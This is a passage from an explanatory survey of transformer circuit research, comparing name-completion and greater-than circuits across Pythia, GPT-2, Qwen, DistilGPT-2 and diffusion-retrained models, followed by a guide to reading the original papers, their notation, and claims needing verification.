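Trott distinguishes five senses in which two models can share a circuit, and three of them cover most of the evidence. The models may have the same types of attention head, such as induction heads. They may use the same algorithm, with these heads passing information to each other in the same order. Or they may have the same layout, with heads doing the same jobs in the same layers and connected in the same way. There is good evidence for shared head types and decent evidence for shared algorithms on simple tasks within one model family, but the evidence is mostly against shared layouts.

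Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested all three in Pythia. They tracked four tasks (name completion, greater-than, gendered pronouns and subject–verb agreement) over 300 billion tokens of training. They used EAP-IG to search for circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and kept the smallest set of edges that reached 80 per cent of the model's performance.

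The same types of attention head appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. In most models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens. Name mover heads formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned to complete names. The smallest model never learned the task. Extra size sped up learning only up to a point. The models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned name completion about as slowly as the one with 160 million.

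In Pythia 160M, individual heads changed function during training, but the model's performance hardly changed. Head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost its function near the end of training, just as head 11.0 took it on.

To find out whether the algorithm survived these swaps, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to score each step of the name circuit. For senders $H$ and receivers $R$, the score is:

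$$\frac{\text{effect of ablating } H \text{ through } R}{\text{effect of ablating everything that could affect } R}$$

For example, $H$ could be the S-inhibition heads and $R$ the name movers. Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed stable in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the name movers and copy-suppression heads that write to the output. A score of 50 per cent means that half of the effect comes from components the description omits.

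The circuits also differed in some details. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of the correct name in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they lower the score of the wrong one, which helps the model. Pythia 160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models' circuits do. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied one family of models on tasks easy enough for small models, and that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

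### Heads that serve two tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that GPT-2 medium has every type of component in the name circuit. The main difference was in the negative name mover, head 19.1, which helps the model by attending only to the repeated name and lowering that name's score. The corresponding heads in Pythia also help the model.

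They then tested the same model on a task called Colored Objects. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. Mover heads again copy the answer, but "content gatherer" heads replace the S-inhibition heads and direct the mover heads by bringing information about the object in question.

Among the top 2 per cent of heads for each task, 25 of 32 were the same. Of the other seven, only name completion uses the three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover, and only the colour task uses the three content gatherers. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 appear in the published circuits for both name completion and the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, although Merullo and colleagues say those two circuits have essentially no heads in common and contrast them with the overlap found here.

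GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. The three S-inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7 per cent.

The researchers had to know the wrong answers in advance, so this repair isn't usable in practice. The effect on later heads is better evidence. When the researchers changed only the S-inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. The link between the two types of head therefore works on text quite unlike the sentences in which Wang and colleagues found it.

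The circuit for a single task can also vary with the prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate name circuit for each prompt. The circuits differed mainly with the order of the two names in GPT-2 small and with the wording in Pythia. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from earlier reuse studies that researchers should not assume either that reuse will occur in a new setting or that it won't.

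### Conflicting results from Qwen

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, which has grouped-query attention. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until the model lost 80 per cent of its performance.

| Model | Heads for name completion | Heads for induction | Heads for facts known to the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
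| Pythia 160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(For the smallest Qwen model, the paper's text says that facts take eight ablations, not one.)

Venkatesh concludes that shared keys and values concentrate circuits in a few heads, which would make many current models easier to analyse than their size suggests. Part of the 50-to-1 gap comes from counting, since disabling one shared value removes six or seven heads at once in these models. Counting can't explain the whole gap, but the two families also differ in training data and tokeniser, and Venkatesh concedes that the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences from those of the attention design.

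The decisive head's location is another reason for doubt. In the two larger Qwen models, it is in layer 0 for both names and facts. A head there reads only embeddings, so it cannot receive a signal from S-inhibition heads as a name mover does. Ablating it may simply damage the input to every later layer, and the control ablations don't rule this out because they targeted heads in other layers. The six models could also barely do the name task. They made the right name only 1.3 to 3.9 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with 35 times for GPT-2 small in Wang and colleagues' tests.

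Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, report different results for the same Qwen2.5-7B. The model completed 95.6 per cent of their name prompts correctly, and its important components included heads in layers 23 and 27 whose outputs favour names such as "Ben" and "Dan". These heads resemble GPT-2's name movers, but Kong and colleagues did not check whether S-inhibition heads direct them. Their results are therefore some evidence that Qwen has heads of this type, but not yet that it uses GPT-2's full algorithm.

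### What distillation keeps

DistilGPT-2 is a six-layer model trained to imitate the output probabilities of the twelve-layer GPT-2 small. In October 2026, Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested both models on 1,000 prompts for each of two tasks.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name completion, accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Name completion, average logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
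| Greater-than, accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Greater-than, probability of valid years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

DistilGPT-2 picks the right name less often than chance, so it systematically prefers the wrong one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may favour whichever name occurs more often, but they did not test this. None of its heads attends selectively to the right name, unlike GPT-2's name mover heads.

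On the greater-than task, the largest contributions moved from layer 9 in GPT-2 to layer 4 in DistilGPT-2. The attention pattern of head 4.1 in DistilGPT-2 has a correlation of 0.945 with that of head 9.1 in GPT-2. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call 9.1 the comparison head, but in Hanna and colleagues' account, heads only retrieve the start year and MLPs do the comparison. The matching attention pattern is therefore evidence that this type of head survived, but not that the whole algorithm did. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they did not verify the full causal chain.

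They propose that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the smaller model's depth. However, DistilGPT-2 was initialized with copies of every other GPT-2 layer, and the study matches its layer 4 with GPT-2's layer 9 by depth. Head 4.1 may therefore have started as a copy of head 9.1, and training may have preserved the mechanism instead of moving it. If so, DistilGPT-2 would also have started with copies of the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and missing layers alone would not explain why it lost their function. Two circuits and one pair of models are too little evidence to settle the question.

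### Retraining a model to fill in masks

A masked diffusion model starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each one. Developers can make one by retraining an ordinary next-token model. In January 2026, Kong and colleagues compared two such 7-billion-parameter models with the models they were retrained from: Dream with Qwen2.5, and DiffuLLaMA with Llama-2.

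Two of their tasks, name completion and greater-than, depend only on earlier text. The other two depend on the whole sequence. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and semantic infilling asks for a missing phrase in the middle of a text. For each model and task, the researchers kept the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. They summarised the depth of the computation with a weighted average, where $A_\ell$ is the total score of the components in layer $\ell$:

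$$\text{average depth}=\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,A_\ell}{\sum_\ell A_\ell}$$

The table converts their overlap scores into approximate numbers of shared edges.

| Task | Pair | Shared edges of 1,000 | Depth before | Depth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | Qwen2.5, Dream | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Name completion | Llama-2, DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen2.5, Dream | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
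| Greater-than | Llama-2, DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5, Dream | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | Llama-2, DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | Qwen2.5, Dream | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Semantic infilling | Llama-2, DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

On the two whole-sequence tasks, the computation moved to much earlier layers in both pairs of models. Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining preserves old pathways where they still suit the task and reorganises them elsewhere. The shift to earlier layers supports this conclusion, and it appeared even when they kept as few as 50 edges. The shared edges support it less well, because Dream retained more of them on semantic infilling than on name completion.

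Even a modest overlap can matter. Two random sets of 1,000 edges from Llama-2's 1.6 million would share less than one on average. When Kong and colleagues ablated the edges that Qwen2.5 and Dream share on name completion, accuracy fell to 28.1 per cent, while ablating the same number of unshared edges left it at 92.4 per cent. But Dream's most important components no longer clearly favoured people's names, and some favoured other proper nouns, such as "Kremlin". A connection can therefore remain after retraining even if the output of its component changes.

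The study covers only prompts that both models in a pair answered correctly, about a fifth of the total for Countdown. Retraining changed the objective, the data and the way the models generate text together, so the results do not show which of these changes moved the computation.

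## How to read the original papers

The original papers on GPT-2 are free to read online, but they use different notation for the same objects, and later papers sometimes misreport earlier ones. Other researchers have challenged several of the best-known results. A newcomer can deal with these problems by learning the tools first and then reading each influential claim alongside a study that tested it.

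### A reading order

It helps to start with code, such as TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, which loads GPT-2 small, ablates an attention head and patches activations on the name-completion task.

| | Work | What to take from it | What can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TransformerLens, demo notebook | How to store, remove and patch activations | The list of other models |
| 2 | Elhage and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | The residual stream and the QK and OV circuits | The eigenvalue test for copying heads |
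| 3 | Olsson and colleagues, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* | The definition of an induction head and the experiment with altered keys | Results for individual models |
| 4 | Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation patching* | What each direction of patching can establish | The finer points of choosing a measure |
| 5 | Wang and colleagues, *Interpretability in the Wild* | Path patching and the paragraph headed "Missing validations and caveats" | The appendices on minimality and backup heads |
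| 6 | Miller and colleagues, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* | How one circuit's score changes with the test | The accompanying software |
| 7 | Geva, Schuster and colleagues, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* | The idea of a neuron as a memory entry | The statistics on how entries combine |
| 8 | Meng and colleagues, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* | Causal tracing, including the appendix on its settings | The derivation of the update and the sample texts |
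| 9 | Hase and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* | The fact-by-fact comparison of tracing and editing | The four variants of the editing task |
| 10 | Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* | Which parts of a circuit recur in other models | The histories of single heads |

Someone mainly interested in BERT can add Clark and colleagues on attention heads and Hewitt and Liang on control tasks.

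Two longer works are useful as references. Nanda's glossary explains most of the field's terms, and he recommends the version on Dynalist over the plain web page. The survey by Barez and colleagues has a table of notation and a section on evaluating claims about mechanisms.

### Notation that changes between papers

Some papers write vectors as rows and compute $xW$, while others write them as columns and compute $Wx$. The same matrix gives different results under the two conventions:

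$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad x=(1,1):\qquad xW=(1,3),\qquad Wx^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

For the same computation, the matrices in a paper that uses column vectors are the transposes of those in a paper that uses row vectors, so products appear in reverse order. The OV circuit is $W_VW_O$ with rows and $W_OW_V$ with columns. TransformerLens uses rows, while Meng and colleagues use columns. Wang and colleagues mix the two, writing $W_QW_K^{\top}$ in row form and $W_OW_V$ in column form.

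A matrix's shape usually shows whether a paper writes vectors as rows or columns, since a row of 768 numbers can multiply a 768-by-64 matrix only from the left. But the combined QK and OV matrices are square, so code runs without a shape error even if they are transposed. Transposing the QK matrix by mistake swaps queries and keys, so a table of which tokens attend to which shows each pair in reverse.

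Head 9.9 may also appear as L9H9 or (9, 9), with both numbers counted from zero. The point separates the layer number from the head number, so 0.1 and 0.10 are different heads. Both are in the names circuit, and a spreadsheet that treats the labels as numbers will merge them.

Layer numbers are less consistent. Meng and colleagues count layers from 1 in their equations but from 0 in their layer-by-layer results. When they say they edit "layer 18" of GPT-2 XL, they are counting from 1, so the same layer is 17 in their released settings. Hase and colleagues count GPT-J's layers from 1 to 28, so their "layers 4 to 9" for MEMIT are layers 3 to 8 in the MEMIT paper, and their default layer for ROME, 6, is layer 5 when counting from 0.

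A plot can also shift the layer number. The TransformerLens notebook patches the residual stream at the start of each layer, so the effect of heads in layers 7 and 8 first appears in the rows for layers 8 and 9.

"Key" and "value" have three meanings. The sizes below are for GPT-2 small.

| Where | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 64 numbers computed from the text at one position | 64 numbers computed from the text at one position |
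| MLP, in Geva, Schuster and colleagues | One neuron's 768 input weights | The same neuron's 768 output weights |
| MLP, in ROME and its successors | All 3,072 neuron activations at one position | The layer's output, 768 numbers |

The names of scores can mislead as well. In the ROME paper, "efficacy" on the question-answering dataset zsRE means that the new answer is the model's top choice, but on CounterFact it means only that the new answer beats the old one. Unedited GPT-2 XL happens to score 22.2 on both. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness as a gap between the circuit's performance and the full model's, so lower is better, but in Khadka's work a perfect circuit scores 1. Wang and colleagues also describe their circuit as 1.1 per cent of the model, counting pairs of a head and a token position, although it contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18 per cent.

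### Four sizes for one model

| Parameters of GPT-2 small | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 117 million | An error in the GPT-2 paper, which OpenAI later corrected |
| 124 million | Everything, with the shared embedding table counted once |
| 85 million | Only the twelve blocks, without the token and position embeddings |
| 163 million | Everything, with a separate copy of the table for unembedding |

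The number of layers and the width identify a model more reliably than its reported parameter count, which can vary within a single source. The TransformerLens notebook gives both 85 and 80 million parameters, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka give both 117 and 124 million. Meng and colleagues list GPT-2 medium at 334 million in one appendix and 345 million in another, although it has 355 million.

### Why the weights may not match the released ones

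Two people can load GPT-2 small and find different numbers in the same matrix. For years, TransformerLens changed the weights by default when it loaded a model:

1. It folded the learned scale and bias of each layer normalisation into the next matrix.
2. It subtracted the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream, because the next normalisation removes the mean anyway.
3. It subtracted the mean from the unembedding, which shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount.

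These steps leave the model's probabilities unchanged, but they alter individual weights, raw logits and the lengths of residual stream vectors. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a new loader that keeps the released weights and applies these steps only on request. A paper's numbers may therefore depend on which loader the researchers used.

The TransformerLens guide *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the processed weights for the logit lens and direct logit attribution, and the raw weights for matching the original model's logits. Processing overwrites the raw weights, so a researcher has to reload the model to get them back.

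Folding the final normalisation also reveals an easily missed bias towards some tokens. The released GPT-2 has no bias term on its logits, but folding creates one. In the TransformerLens notebook, this term is 2.90 for " John" and 1.60 for " Mary". All else being equal, the difference of 1.30 makes " John" about 3.7 times as likely as " Mary". This difference is over a third of the average logit difference in the names task.

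Averaging over two prompts with the names swapped cancels this preference. In the notebook's example, the correct name leads by 4.28 when it is " John" and by 2.74 when it is " Mary". The fixed preference raises the first lead and lowers the second by the same amount, so it does not affect their average, 3.51.

### A checklist for any claimed mechanism

1. Which model and prompts did the researchers use? Results from a few templates may not hold for other text.
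2. What did they measure? A logit difference compares two tokens and ignores all others.
3. What did they put in place of the removed part? Zeros, averages and values from another prompt remove different information. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results.
4. What was the baseline? An effect means little unless other components went through the same test.
5. What did they hold out? Testing a mechanism on the prompts used to find it is a weak test.
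6. Has anyone reproduced the result, and in which model?

The table applies these questions to one claim from the names-circuit paper and one from the ROME paper.

| | Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy the right name to the output | Middle MLPs at the last subject token help recall facts |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompts | GPT-2 small, 15 templates | GPT-2 XL, 1,000 facts it already knows |
| Measure | Logit difference between two names | Probability of the right answer |
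| Replacement | The head's output for the same sentence with three unrelated names | Noise in the subject's embeddings, then original MLP outputs restored ten layers at a time |
| Baseline | All other heads | Attention outputs over equally wide windows |
| Held out | No separate templates, but a second test of copying | No separate facts, but several kinds of noise |
| Reproduced | In GPT-2 medium and Pythia | In four other models by the same team, and in newer models by others |

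For the first claim, path patching and the separate copying test both show that the three heads write the right name directly to the output when GPT-2 small runs normally. But the model can do the task without them, because backup heads take over. The experiments don't show what the heads do in other kinds of text.

Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis to see whether the circuit replicated in GPT-2 medium. They found that some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to the two names, and suspected more complex behaviour. Merullo and colleagues later followed the same path-patching procedure on GPT-2 medium and found the same circuit, with heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.14 performing S-inhibition.

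For the second claim, causal tracing shows that the middle MLPs help the model recover the answer, but it does not place a fact in a single layer. The most effective layer to restore seems to vary between facts. When Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at the last subject token, the answer's probability averaged 15.0 per cent at layer 15, the best layer overall, and 19.5 per cent with the best layer chosen separately for each fact. Choosing the highest of many noisy values would widen this gap somewhat.

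The traces also depend on the amount of noise. Noise with a third of the usual standard deviation hardly lowered the model's performance, which left little to restore. Hase and colleagues showed that the success of ROME's edits does not establish where the facts are stored either.

### Why to go back to the source

In October 2026, Faumi and Sumanathilaka wrote that the names circuit has 24 heads. Their own table lists 26, as does the original paper, but the two lists differ.

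| | Original paper, 2022 | Distillation paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads found only in this list | 5.8, 5.9, 9.7, 10.1 | 5.1, 7.2, 7.10, 9.1 |
| Head 0.1 | Duplicate-token | Previous-token |
| Heads 10.6 and 11.2 | Backup name movers | Name movers |

Three of the four added heads (5.1, 7.10 and 9.1) belong to the greater-than circuit that Hanna and colleagues described, so the two circuits may have been mixed up. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues listed the same duplicate-token, induction and name mover heads as the original. The newest paper is therefore not always the best source for an old result.

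The main finding about DistilGPT-2, that it prefers the wrong name, still holds because it describes the model's output. The patching test is less reliable. Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested the seven listed heads whose layer numbers also exist in the six-layer model. But DistilGPT-2 started with copies of every other GPT-2 layer, so its layer 5 does not come from GPT-2's layer 5, and head 5.5 in one model might not correspond to head 5.5 in the other.

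### Corrections and unreviewed reports

Preprint servers keep every version of a paper, and comparing the first abstract with the latest often shows what changed. For example, Baroni and colleagues softened their claim about layer normalisation between versions. Researchers may correct a web report on the page itself, as Elhage and colleagues did after a software bug affected their diagram of how heads compose.

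The code can settle contradictions within a paper. For example, Meng and colleagues report using 50 random prefixes to compute ROME's key in the main text, but 20 in an appendix. The layer normalisation formula in an appendix by Wang and colleagues sums the squared deviations without averaging them, which, taken literally, would make every normalised vector in GPT-2 small about 28 times too short. A code repository's issues page may also list known errors.

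Readers can find other researchers' criticism of a paper by searching the papers that cite it for words such as "reply", "revisiting" and "reproducibility". Such a search would find Wu and colleagues' reply on the subspace illusion and Suresh and Hariharan's report that they could not reproduce AlphaEdit's text quality.

Several founding works, including those by Elhage and Olsson and their colleagues, came out as web reports without formal peer review. Barez and colleagues color some of their citations orange for formally published work and green for research without peer review. Peer review does not guarantee accuracy, though, since the papers on ROME and the names circuit both appeared at reviewed conferences and each contains small errors or contradictions.

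Checking whether outsiders can repeat a result is usually more informative. Readers can use the TransformerLens notebook to find induction head 5.5 in GPT-2 small with a few lines of code and repeated random tokens, so they don't have to trust the original report that such heads exist. The broader claim that these heads drive in-context learning needed separate tests, and Yin and Steinhardt's results only partly support it.

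Reports on closed models such as Claude deserve more caution because outsiders cannot run the same experiments. If the researchers release their tool for an open model, others can check that the method works on that model, but they still cannot check the findings about the closed one.
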